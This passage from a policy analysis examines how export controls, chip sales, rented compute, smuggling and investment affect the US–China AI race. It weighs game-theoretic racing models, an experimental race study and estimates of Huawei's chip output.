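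The model is also less realistic in its result for a fourth racer. Spending 95% of compute on research and 5% on safety leaves none for serving customers. The model doesn't count what customers pay, but real companies need that revenue to buy chips. The model also assumes that an extra laboratory adds no danger by itself when all of them work at the same pace. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed danger of its own, more racers can make each one slow down, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

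All the laboratories in the table start level, so it doesn't directly show what happens when an existing rival gets closer. The same formulas allow a rough calculation for two laboratories. The leader's hurdle is about 4.3% when it is six months ahead, and rises to 5.0% when the other catches up. A third racer raises it to 8.3%. So if Chinese laboratories already count as contenders, closing the gap would push the leader to go faster, but by much less than a new contender would.

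In the model, when one laboratory slows down, its rivals also slow a little instead of taking advantage, which is not what people usually expect of a race. If one of the three cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is only about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it applied to all three. Gan warns that the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and that they could also speed up.

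He models laboratories, not countries. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock*, deals with restraint between countries and how they could verify it.

### When a leader would wait for its rival

Fudenberg and Koh find conditions under which the leader would stop to let a rival catch up, which never happens in the models described so far. In their model, two companies can change speed at any moment, from a complete stop to a maximum, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady pace. The companies face a risk of disaster only while the more advanced one is beyond what that knowledge can handle, and a disaster would end both companies' profits for good. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

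When the risk is low, both companies race. When it is high, it no longer makes sense for either to race regardless of what the other does, and they can settle into developing AI only as fast as safety knowledge allows. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety knowledge as a share of the maximum speed. If both companies slow from full speed to g, each gives up (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth, and they can sustain the slowdown if the hazard of racing is at least that high. A company that slows alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress lowers its profits by the same amount whether or not it slows. It will slow alone only if the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1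 and g = 0.5, the boundary is 0.5 for a joint slowdown and 1 for slowing alone.

At a hazard of 0.9, between those boundaries, the leader's choice depends on the size of the gap. The leader can race permanently, or it can advance only as fast as safety knowledge while the follower catches up at full speed. Racing is worth 0.345 per unit of current profit. If the gap is 0.1 and the leader expects both companies to go slowly once they are level, waiting is worth 0.370, so it waits. At a gap of 0.4, waiting takes longer and is worth only 0.339, so it races. By the same formulas, the two options are equal at a gap of about 0.29.

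Here a closer rival makes the leader slow down, which is the best formal support for parity in this literature. But if the leader expects the rival to keep racing after it catches up, waiting is worth only 0.340 even at the small gap, and the leader races from the start. So American support that narrowed the gap would help only if Washington already had good reason to believe that China would then slow down.

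Secrecy makes such trust harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that can hide a new model until they release it. The longer a company can hide a model, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival notices. In much of the intermediate range, a joint slowdown becomes impossible if models can stay hidden long enough. Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance makes a race safer, but the teams in their analysis choose only once. Companies that can keep adjusting their speed need information to catch a rival that cheats and respond.

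### What people did in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simplified race. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe move took a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe move took them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe moves also raised the player's risk of a setback at the end if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

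The results supported neither hypothesis the researchers had registered in advance. Participants who faced a maximum risk of 90% played unsafe about as often as those who faced 60%. Participants' general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that the odds of a participant playing unsafe were nearly twice as high after the opponent had made an unsafe move. Players who were behind also seemed more inclined to play unsafe, and players who were ahead seemed less inclined.

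The evidence that position matters is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one of the two fullest statistical models, each step a player was ahead cut the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter when both players had just played safe, but this was barely significant (p = 0.048). In the other, which left out the participant's first move, the effect wasn't significant (p = 0.113). The effect also reversed for participants who had just played unsafe. The researchers chose these analyses after seeing that their main hypotheses had failed, so another experiment should confirm the results before anyone relies on them.

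Even if position does affect how much risk a competitor takes, that doesn't settle whether to help a follower. Helping the follower catch up also shrinks the leader's lead, which gives the follower less reason to take risks and the leader more. If position affects both in the same way, the two changes are roughly equal and opposite, and the result depends on whose risk-taking is more dangerous. The leader's probably is, if its models are the most powerful, though Chinese models have had weaker safeguards.

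The effect of the opponent's last move suggests that how a follower catches up may matter more than how close it gets. If a Chinese company caught up by releasing a poorly tested model, American companies might test less, but they might not if the model had been carefully tested. Chip sales don't determine which kind of model the Chinese company releases.

The game also differs greatly from the real race. A setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a catastrophe from AI would hurt everybody. The participants were individuals playing for small stakes, not companies that answer to boards, investors and governments.

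### Whom American laboratories are racing

All these models assume that the leader is watching the rival in question. American laboratories also watch each other, and their closest competitors are usually American. The leading American companies are often about a month apart, while the best Chinese companies are about six months behind them.

Suppose, using the derivation from *Racing to the Precipice*, that the leader has a capability of 0.8, a second American laboratory has 0.75 and a Chinese one has 0.6, all with an enmity of 0.5. The American rival limits the leader's safety to its lead divided by the enmity, 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. With only the Chinese rival, the limit would be 0.4. If American chips raised the Chinese laboratory's capability to 0.7, that limit would fall to 0.2, which is still above 0.1, so the leader's choice wouldn't change. The Chinese laboratory would affect that choice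 only after passing the second American laboratory.

Different levels of enmity can reverse this. If the second American laboratory minds losing much less, with an enmity of 0.1, it allows the leader a safety of 0.5. The Chinese laboratory's limit of 0.4 is then stricter, and chips that raised its capability to 0.7 would cut the leader's safety in half. The leader's safety depends on the size of the gap relative to how badly the rival wants to avoid losing. American companies compete fiercely for customers, but they probably fear losing to one another less than a government might fear foreign domination.

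The best real-world test so far is DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model impressive in a post on X and wrote, "we will pull up some releases". President Trump described the release as a wake-up call for American industry. OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but it had announced the model in December and already planned to release it around the end of January.

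R1 changed what American leaders said and may have brought a few releases forward. Evidence that it made any training run start earlier is much harder to find. An earlier release can mean less testing, which matters for safety, but it doesn't necessarily bring AGI closer.

Amodei responded with an essay about export controls. Amadori and colleagues quote him as writing that companies in democracies need better models than China's "if we want to prevail". He proposed slowing China down, and since he saw R1 as part of an existing trend, he had little reason to change Anthropic's plans.

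Companies' statements about China are weak evidence, because a company that wants lighter regulation or tighter export controls has reason to stress Chinese competition whether or not it affects the company's pace of work. Internal documents showing that a company decided to move faster or test less because of a Chinese release would be better evidence, but none have become public.

The evidence suggests that American laboratories are, for now, responding mainly to each other. That could change if a Chinese model took the lead, since R1 drew a strong reaction even though it was not ahead.

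### Whether China is racing to AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the race to AGI is largely an American narrative. He says American companies and officials pursue AGI as a source of lasting power and assume that China is doing the same, without much evidence that its government is. He still finds it plausible, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that AI could at some point let the leading country hold its advantage indefinitely.

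Chinese companies are the strongest evidence against him. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg headline in which Alibaba's chief executive calls AGI the company's primary objective. Talk of AGI attracts investors and researchers, so it may overstate how much a company spends on that goal. But Alibaba and DeepSeek build models near the frontier, and their American competitors would have to take those models seriously whatever the companies' motives.

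The Chinese government, by contrast, seems to care more about practical uses of AI than about AGI. Chan holds this view, and it fits Beijing's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which sets targets for how widely people and companies use AI by 2027 and 2030. Officials who say that development comes first, as Gao Wen did in Hong Kong, may mean this kind of use. None of this rules out a secret project or a change of policy. Beijing could suddenly come to care about AGI if its leaders concluded that an American company was about to build it.

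In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the dispute is over how much enmity to assign to China. If the Chinese government mostly wants useful applications, it might not mind much if an American company reached AGI first. With an enmity of 0.2 and a gap of 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety, and modest chip sales would do less harm than in the earlier example. If the Chinese government believes that losing means permanent American domination, its enmity is close to 1, and the same gap allows a safety level of only about 0.2.

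Rendall and colleagues warned that American rhetoric can affect which of these is true. Cutting off chips can also affect it if officials justify the cut-off as a way to dominate China. The leader also acts on what it believes about its rival. An American laboratory that wrongly thought China was racing would cut its precautions as much as if China were racing, at least until it learned otherwise.

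The American government may respond more to Chinese competition than the laboratories do. In Gan's model, a common rule slows takeoff far more than one laboratory's restraint does, and only a government could impose such a rule on every American company. President Trump has rejected a slowdown, arguing that China could pull ahead. A closer Chinese rival could therefore shorten the race by giving Washington another reason not to slow all the laboratories down, even if none of them worked faster. But Trump took that position when the American lead was about six months, and it is not yet clear how large a lead would change his mind.

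## How much American chips and money add to Chinese progress

How much American chips help China approach AGI depends on how many of them Chinese laboratories use. Chips that Washington approves for export may never ship, or may sit in a warehouse after they do. Chinese laboratories also train models on rented chips that never enter China.

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's calculating speed with that of Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022. By this measure, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's supply at about 2.8 million in April 2026. It notes that the measure leaves out memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is. In October the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, put the supply at 4.6 million, according to the Russian site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning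 Post. China added chips in those six months, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference.

### Where the compute comes from

Mint reports that the Institute for Progress attributes 24% of China's AI compute to remote access and about 22% to smuggling. The remaining 54% comes from chips that China bought legally or made itself. Domestic output is still small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The Institute for Progress expects US-designed chips to provide about 65% of China's compute in 2027.

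Estimates of the share of China's compute that comes from remote access vary a lot. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November, puts it at roughly a fifth, down from more than a third in April, after the newsletter changed its model. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add over 60% to China's compute. Rented chips would then make up about 38% of the enlarged total, close to ChinaTalk's April estimate.

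Rented chips matter more for the race than their share of compute suggests, because they are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic alone was using roughly that much by the end of 2025. Nearly all the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites with Chinese tenants is in three data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, so American officials know which sites to check.

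The models contain some evidence that Chinese laboratories use chips they can't legally import. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found what ChinaTalk calls the fingerprint of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. Washington allows Nvidia to sell China the previous generation, Hopper, but has never approved Blackwell. The Indian Express describes the fingerprints as numerical patterns in the models' published parameters. The patterns suggest that the models were trained on Blackwell chips, but they don't show where the chips were or how many were used. A laboratory that rented Blackwell chips in Johor before November 2026 may have broken no rule, or at least none that BIS was enforcing.

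Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI collected allegations of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025 that add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what China had legally imported or made at home by the end of 2025. Epoch doesn't treat that total as an upper limit, because reporters and investigators miss some cases. The Institute for Progress's estimate of 22% would be about a million H100-equivalents in 2026. Either smuggling grew very fast within a year or the two groups count differently.

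Trade statistics and prosecutions at least show that the quantities are large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* finds this mismatch consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. In a single case in March 2026, American prosecutors alleged a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology, according to Reuters.

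### Approved, shipped and installed chips

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that exporters had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The data cover December 2025 to May 2026. Some of the chips came from AMD, and Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu.

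Some buyers were not building frontier models. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports approvals of almost 100,000 chips for the ride-hailing company DiDi, more than a tenth of the total. All the orders Mathur lists had the status "not shipped".

ByteDance and Alibaba applied to BIS for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and ChinaTalk reports that BIS returned every application without a decision. Those chips would have added about as much compute as Chinese companies already rent.

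Shipments started late, and no approved buyer had received an H200 by May. In July, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India. ByteDance and Tencent took deliveries in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Much of the allowance was meant for Hong Kong, but *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Hong Kong can't supply enough power to run the chips.

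Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number approved. On 17 November the company announced that it had stopped these shipments and left them out of its forecast (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). It apparently hadn't resumed them by early December. The halt may not last, because later in November Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, the strongest advocate of the sales.

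The Indian Express, citing Reuters, also reports that about 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing to let them in. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which imply a price of only $4,000 each if the company sold all of them in the quarter to October. Most of the 600,000 may be chips that buyers have ordered, or Nvidia may still own them. In either case they aren't training Chinese models. Of the nearly 900,000 approved chips, about a tenth may have reached a buyer, and probably fewer are running.

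### From compute to months

The Institute for Progress estimates that a sixteenfold American advantage in training compute produces a lead of 13 months before accounting for distillation, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026), a compilation of public estimates. With distillation, the institute says, Chinese laboratories recover about half of the gap. A rough conversion assumes that every doubling of compute is worth the same number of months. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each is worth 3.25 months before distillation. Two other rules of thumb give different values.

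| Estimate | American compute advantage | Lead in months | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 5 times | 3 to 6 | 1.3 to 2.6 |
| Institute for Progress, with distillation | 16 times | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| Institute for Progress, without distillation | 16 times | 13 | 3.25 |
| Astral Codex Ten | 10 times | 12 to 24 | 3.6 to 7.2 |

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* attributes its low value to how thinly each country spreads its chips. When it was written, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI had 5 to 10% and DeepSeek had barely 1%. A laboratory trains its models on its own chips, so a country that concentrated its supply in one project could catch up without importing anything. For the same reason, 75,000 chips could help one small laboratory a great deal but make little difference if several large companies divided them.

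The next table applies the full range, from 1.3 to 7.2 months per doubling, to China's estimated 4.6 million H100-equivalents. Each licensed chip counts as one H100-equivalent, since an H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory. The figures assume that the chips are installed and that distillation continues as before.

| Change | China's compute | Chinese models arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 licensed chips | +1.7% | 1 to 5 days earlier |
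| All 879,868 approved chips | +19% | 0.3 to 1.8 months earlier |
| All 3.4 million requested chips | +74% | 1.0 to 5.8 months earlier |
| No remote access, 2026 | −24% | 0.5 to 2.9 months later |
| No remote access, end of 2027 | −32% | 0.7 to 4.0 months later |
| No remote access or smuggling, 2026 | −46% | 1.1 to 6.4 months later |

The 2027 row uses an Institute for Progress forecast, made before the November rule, that rented compute would grow to 2.8 million of China's 8.8 million H100-equivalents. By these estimates, the sales that drew most of the political attention have so far added much less to China's compute than renting or smuggling.

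ChinaTalk uses a slightly different measure, how much later Chinese companies would reach a given amount of compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. It estimates a delay of a little over a month by the end of 2028 for every ten percentage points of rented compute that the new rule actually stops. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require the rule to stop somewhat more than half of the renting.

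A delay in compute causes a shorter delay in capability, because laboratories keep finding better methods while they wait for chips. ChinaTalk expects the gap in capability to be narrower than the gap in compute. It also points to a possible loophole in the rule. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, earns 69% of its revenue from what it describes as a global technology company with a short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this customer is ByteDance, and the rule would exempt most of that compute if ByteDance could present it as a system for recommending videos. The rule also doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States.

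Reports about individual companies suggest longer delays than the national averages do. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites people familiar with two leading developers. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, and the new rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The gap between Moonshot's big releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Paul Triolo says Moonshot relies on foreign data centres more than most, so its losses would be far greater than 24%. The predictions about release dates are anonymous and were made within weeks of the rule, and Zhipu's release was already late.

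Chinese executives have been saying for some time that they don't have enough chips. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* describes an industry discussion where one speaker suspected that American companies have stronger unreleased systems, built with far more compute and capital. An executive may complain about chips to excuse a weak model, so companies' actions are better evidence. Few companies turn away paying customers if they can avoid it, but after releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot came close to its server limit and stopped accepting new subscribers while it added capacity, as Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports.

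Policy could make a larger difference by 2030. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares two scenarios. In the first, Washington lets Chinese companies rent from large American cloud providers, and the American compute advantage peaks at 7 times in 2027 and falls to 5 times in 2030, or 3 times if China's chip industry does well. In the second, Washington enforces strict controls and ends H200 licences, and the advantage reaches 12 times in 2027 and 17 times in 2030, or 5 times if China's chip industry does well.

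If China's chip industry is weak, the United States would have 5 times China's compute in 2030 under one policy and 17 times under the other. At 1.3 to 7.2 months per doubling, that difference is equivalent to 2 to 13 months of lead. If the industry is strong, the ratios would be 3 and 5, a difference of 1 to 5 months. Rhodium's ratios are not directly comparable with the 16 times cited earlier because Rhodium compares all installed compute, while the Institute for Progress counts compute for training AI.

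### Whether China's chips come out of American supply

If chips are scarce, selling them to China could delay the first AGI by slowing the leading American laboratory. Gan's model of takeoff includes a formula for how much longer takeoff lasts when a laboratory has less compute for research.

In his calibration, compute doubles every six months and the pace of progress rises with the square root of the compute spent on research, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast. Research capacity therefore doubles every year. Suppose that a laboratory has only a fraction f of the research compute it would otherwise have had, and that takeoff would otherwise have lasted 18 months. Its new length in months, T, satisfies

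2^(T/12) = 1 + (2^(18/12) − 1)/√f

If the laboratory loses half of its research compute, f is 0.5, the right side is about 3.59, and T is 22.1 months. If it loses 5%, the right side is about 2.88 and T is 18.3 months, a delay of nine days. The delays are short mainly because compute keeps growing, so a slower laboratory has more of it when it reaches each later stage. The square root matters less, since a 5% loss would still lead to a takeoff of only 18.4 months if progress were proportional to research compute.

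The approved sales could cause a loss of about 5%. According to Hudson Institute, the Institute for Progress estimates that the United States will produce chips equal to 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, in 2026. Assuming one B300 does the work of 2.5 H200s, the 879,868 approved chips equal about 350,000 B300s, or 5% of production. The 3.4 million requested chips would be nearly 20%, enough to lengthen takeoff to 19.3 months. The roughly 80,000 that Nvidia seems to have sold would delay it by about a day.

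Even these figures are probably too high. They assume that American laboratories would have received every chip China bought, but social media companies and foreign governments buy AI chips too. They also assume that the loss continues throughout takeoff, but 5% of one year's production soon becomes a smaller share of a stock that doubles every six months.

The evidence that H200 production displaces newer chips is indirect. The Institute for Progress argues that if supply is short, making Hopper chips such as the H200 for China directly reduces the number of Blackwells that can be made for the United States and its allies. Both need much of the same high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, and the same manufacturing and packaging capacity. This shows that displacement is possible, but not that Nvidia has built fewer Blackwells because of China. The certificate that exporters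 must provide under the January 2026 rule covers existing American orders, but it can't easily account for chips that Nvidia would have made if it had used the memory differently.

Displacement is much clearer with rented chips, because two customers can't use the same processor at the same time. Operators in Southeast Asia now need to replace their Chinese customers, and a researcher in Singapore told the Wall Street Journal that only American companies could match the lost demand, as Mint reports. Aolani, a cloud company in the region, had $2.5 billion of hardware at the start of 2026 and ByteDance as a major customer. It wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its clients by mid-2027.

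The chips that Chinese companies rent in Johor are more useful to American laboratories than new ones from a factory, because they are already installed in data centres with electricity. American companies are struggling to build enough data centres at home. If power is what limits them, selling an H200 to China doesn't reduce the computing power available to them, but they could immediately use a chip in Johor that a Chinese company stopped renting.

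American companies would gain little from getting the chips that China rents. If American compute is six times China's, as in Rhodium's estimate before stricter enforcement, the 24% of its compute that China rents equals 4% of American compute. By Gan's formula, adding 4% would shorten an 18-month takeoff by about a week. So closing off remote access could bring the first AGI slightly sooner if American companies got all the chips and used them for research, but some operators may instead smuggle the chips into China.

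### When helping China would bring AGI forward

A Chinese company gains more from the approved chips than an American one loses. The chips equal 5% of a year's American production but 19% of China's supply. If a Chinese laboratory were going through the same 18-month takeoff, 19% more research compute would shorten it by about a month, while the American laboratory would take nine days longer. The gap between them would shrink by roughly five weeks, but the American laboratory would still build the first AGI, slightly later than it otherwise would have.

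American chips would have to speed up China's own progress by more than its current lag of about six months for that progress to bring the first AGI forward. In the table above, all 3.4 million requested chips would gain China slightly less than that, even at the most generous conversion. Unrestricted sales could add more. The Institute for Progress calculated that they would reduce the American compute advantage to between 6.7 and 1.2 times, depending on how much China bought and how widely developers adopt FP4, a number format that makes newer chips faster. At 1.2 times, the two countries would have nearly equal compute, and a Chinese company could reach AGI first through better engineering or a more concentrated effort.

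Chinese discoveries could also speed up American laboratories. If a Chinese company uses its new chips to find a more efficient training method and publishes it, an American laboratory can apply the method to far more hardware. In Gan's formula, an American laboratory that had lost 5% of its research compute would make up for the loss if Chinese ideas made the remaining 95% about 5.3% more productive. Any larger improvement would bring AGI forward. That is a small gain for an industry in which, as Amodei said in 2025, the cost of a given level of quality was falling fourfold a year. But only discoveries that the American chips made possible would count, and American laboratories might soon have made some of them anyway.

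So exports at the scale of 2026 hardly affect the date of the first AGI in either direction, unless they also change how fast American companies choose to develop AI. They have a larger effect on the gap between American and Chinese AI.

### American money

American investors once played a substantial part in Chinese AI. In *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies*, a 2023 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Weinstein and Luong counted 401 deals with American participants between 2015 and 2021, about 17% of all investments in Chinese AI companies. The deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37% of all the money invested in Chinese AI companies in those years. That total includes money from Chinese and other investors in the same deals, so the Americans contributed less than $40.2 billion.

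Since 2 January 2025 a Treasury rule has restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies. It forbids Americans to finance companies that develop AI for military use or train systems using more than 10^25 operations. Americans must report investments in companies working on somewhat smaller systems. The rule exempts publicly traded shares, so American funds can still buy stock in listed Chinese AI companies. In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law through the COINS Act, part of the annual defence law, and gave the Treasury 450 days to write new regulations.

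No comparable count of American investment seems to exist for 2025 or 2026, but national totals suggest that the amount can't be large. Heffernan reports private AI investment of $12.4 billion in China in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States. Americans are unlikely to have provided as much as a third of the Chinese total under the new rule, and even that would have been about $4 billion. The comparison is complicated by Chinese state funds, which private totals leave out and which could replace some of the foreign money.

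Chinese companies are short of both money and chips, as Chan noted. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, describes how these shortages have pushed Chinese developers towards more efficient models. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

The largest companies seem to be limited more by chips than by money. At $30,000 each, the 3.4 million chips in the licence applications would cost $102 billion. Heffernan reports that Goldman Sachs expected Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance to spend about that much on all AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026. They could hardly have paid for every chip as well as the buildings and power to run them, so they would probably have bought fewer than the applications covered. But they could clearly have afforded far more than the roughly 80,000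 that Nvidia delivered.

If Washington lifted every restriction, money would soon become the limit on Chinese compute. Goldman Sachs expected the five largest American cloud companies to spend $764 billion in 2026, about 7.5 times as much as the four Chinese ones. If both sides bought chips in proportion to their budgets, the American compute advantage would eventually fall from the present 16 times towards 7.5 times. China's relative compute would then a little more than double, which would gain it between one and eight months. This comparison is rough because the budgets cover more than chips and the 16 times refers only to training.

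American capital could matter more to start-ups such as Moonshot, which lack the profits of Alibaba or Tencent. Money lets them hire researchers and outbid other companies for the chips already in China. It adds to China's supply of compute only if they can spend it on imported chips or rented compute, and the November rule has made renting harder. While chip controls hold, American investment would mostly change which Chinese companies get the compute. That could still narrow the gap if the money went to the best laboratory, because a project's compute matters more than the national total.

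## Whether restriction speeds up China's own chip industry

Some critics of export controls think the policy backfires by sending Chinese customers to Huawei, which eventually leaves China with more computing power than it would have had otherwise. This is true only if the policy has increased Chinese chip output, or led Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently, by enough to outweigh the computing power that the controls kept out.

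Controls can raise China's chip output and still leave it with less compute overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China would import 100 units of compute a year and make 10 without controls, but import 30 and make 40 with them. Its total would fall from 110 units to 70 even though its own output quadrupled, so rising Huawei sales alone would not prove that the policy had failed.

The stronger the chips Washington withholds, the more chips China has to make to replace them. By Epoch AI's estimates, the average AI chip that Huawei makes in 2026 has about 0.6 times the processing power of an H100. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, so China would need about 170,000 extra Huawei chips to make up for 100,000 H200s. The weaker H20 has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, so about 28,000 extra Huawei chips could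 replace 100,000 H20s. The real number is probably higher, because the H20 runs finished models better than its processing power suggests, but a ban on weak chips is still far more likely to backfire than a ban on strong ones.

### How demand moved to Chinese chipmakers

Chinese customers have shifted towards domestic chips. Baptista and Pan report figures from the market research firm IDC for the first half of 2026 in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. That gave Nvidia 34% of the market and Huawei 28%. Alibaba's chip unit, Cambricon, Baidu's chip unit and Hygon together had another 19%.

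These figures don't fit Jensen Huang's claim that Nvidia's share had fallen to zero, though IDC didn't specify which Nvidia products it counted or whether they included smuggled ones. The figures do show buyers switching from graphics processors, the kind of chip Nvidia makes, to other AI chips, nearly all of them Chinese. Shipments of graphics processors fell by about 350,000 over the year, while shipments of the other chips rose by about 450,000.

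Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Eric Xu, who heads the company, said in October that its Ascend chips already outsold Nvidia's in China, based on Huawei's own data, as ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports. He conceded that Chinese chips are weaker than imported ones but said they have the advantage of guaranteed supply.

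It is harder to say how much of this shift the controls caused. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 plan and its national chip investment fund years before the controls, so China was going to build a chip industry anyway. But subsidizing chip factories doesn't make companies like Alibaba buy worse chips, and Chinese internet companies mostly bought Nvidia's products while they could do so freely. ServerNews traces Beijing's urgent push towards domestic chips to the H20 ban of 2025. The controls probably gave Chinese chipmakers large customers with no better choice, which state money had not done.

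Such customers also improve the product. Huawei's software platform, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei learns what to fix from each such failure. By October 2026 DeepSeek had been working with Huawei chips for more than a year and had published tools to help other developers use them. Epoch AI thinks this process could eventually make CANN competitive, but says it is still years behind.

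### How much computing power Huawei produces

Xu admitted that Huawei can't make enough chips even for China. This limits how much export controls can help the company now, because extra orders can't increase its output this year. They can raise prices and pay for expansion, but expanding takes time.

Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in the Biden White House and so has a stake in their success, published the estimate in December 2025. It assumes that Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, a case he considered very favourable to Huawei. In his middle case, Huawei makes half as many chips and produces 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027. Huawei's output grows but falls relative to Nvidia's because Nvidia is increasing both the number and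 the power of its chips.

Huawei has since done better than most forecasters expected. The Commerce Department had said China would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and McGuire's favourable case of 800,000 was twice the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about 800,000. But many were only partly Chinese, because the 910C contained processors from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

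For 2026 Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Huawei chips, of which about a third still depend on foreign memory.

| Huawei chip | Estimated number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower type, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

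Together these chips equal about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal 23 million H100s, so Huawei produces just under 4% as much computing power, close to McGuire's figure. Even at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the ratio is 6%.

A rough calculation suggests that this output is smaller than the compute the controls kept out, even if China would have made no AI chips without them. If the other Chinese chipmakers' products are as powerful as Huawei's, total Chinese output in 2026 is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Before the controls, China provided 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue, according to McGuire. A fifth of Nvidia's output in 2026 would be 4.6 million H100-equivalents.

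China gets some of that compute anyway. By the Institute for Progress's figures, it rents or smuggles about 2.1 million H100-equivalents. The chips that Nvidia still ships to China might add 0.2 million a year if they are about as powerful as the H20. Subtracting both leaves about 2.3 million that China doesn't get, well above the 1.5 million it makes. The claim would hold for 2026 only if China's share of Nvidia's output would have fallen below about 17% without controls. That is possible, but the calculation already favours the claim, because it attributes every chip China makes to the controls and counts compute that China built up over several years as if it had all arrived in one.

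### Why China can't simply make more

The most pressing shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. With ordinary memory, an AI chip would be idle much of the time, because it calculates faster than the memory can supply it with data. HBM solves this by stacking memory dies, which are thin pieces of silicon, and placing the stack beside the processor, with thousands of tiny wires connecting the two. Stacking is difficult, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only recently begun to do it in quantity.

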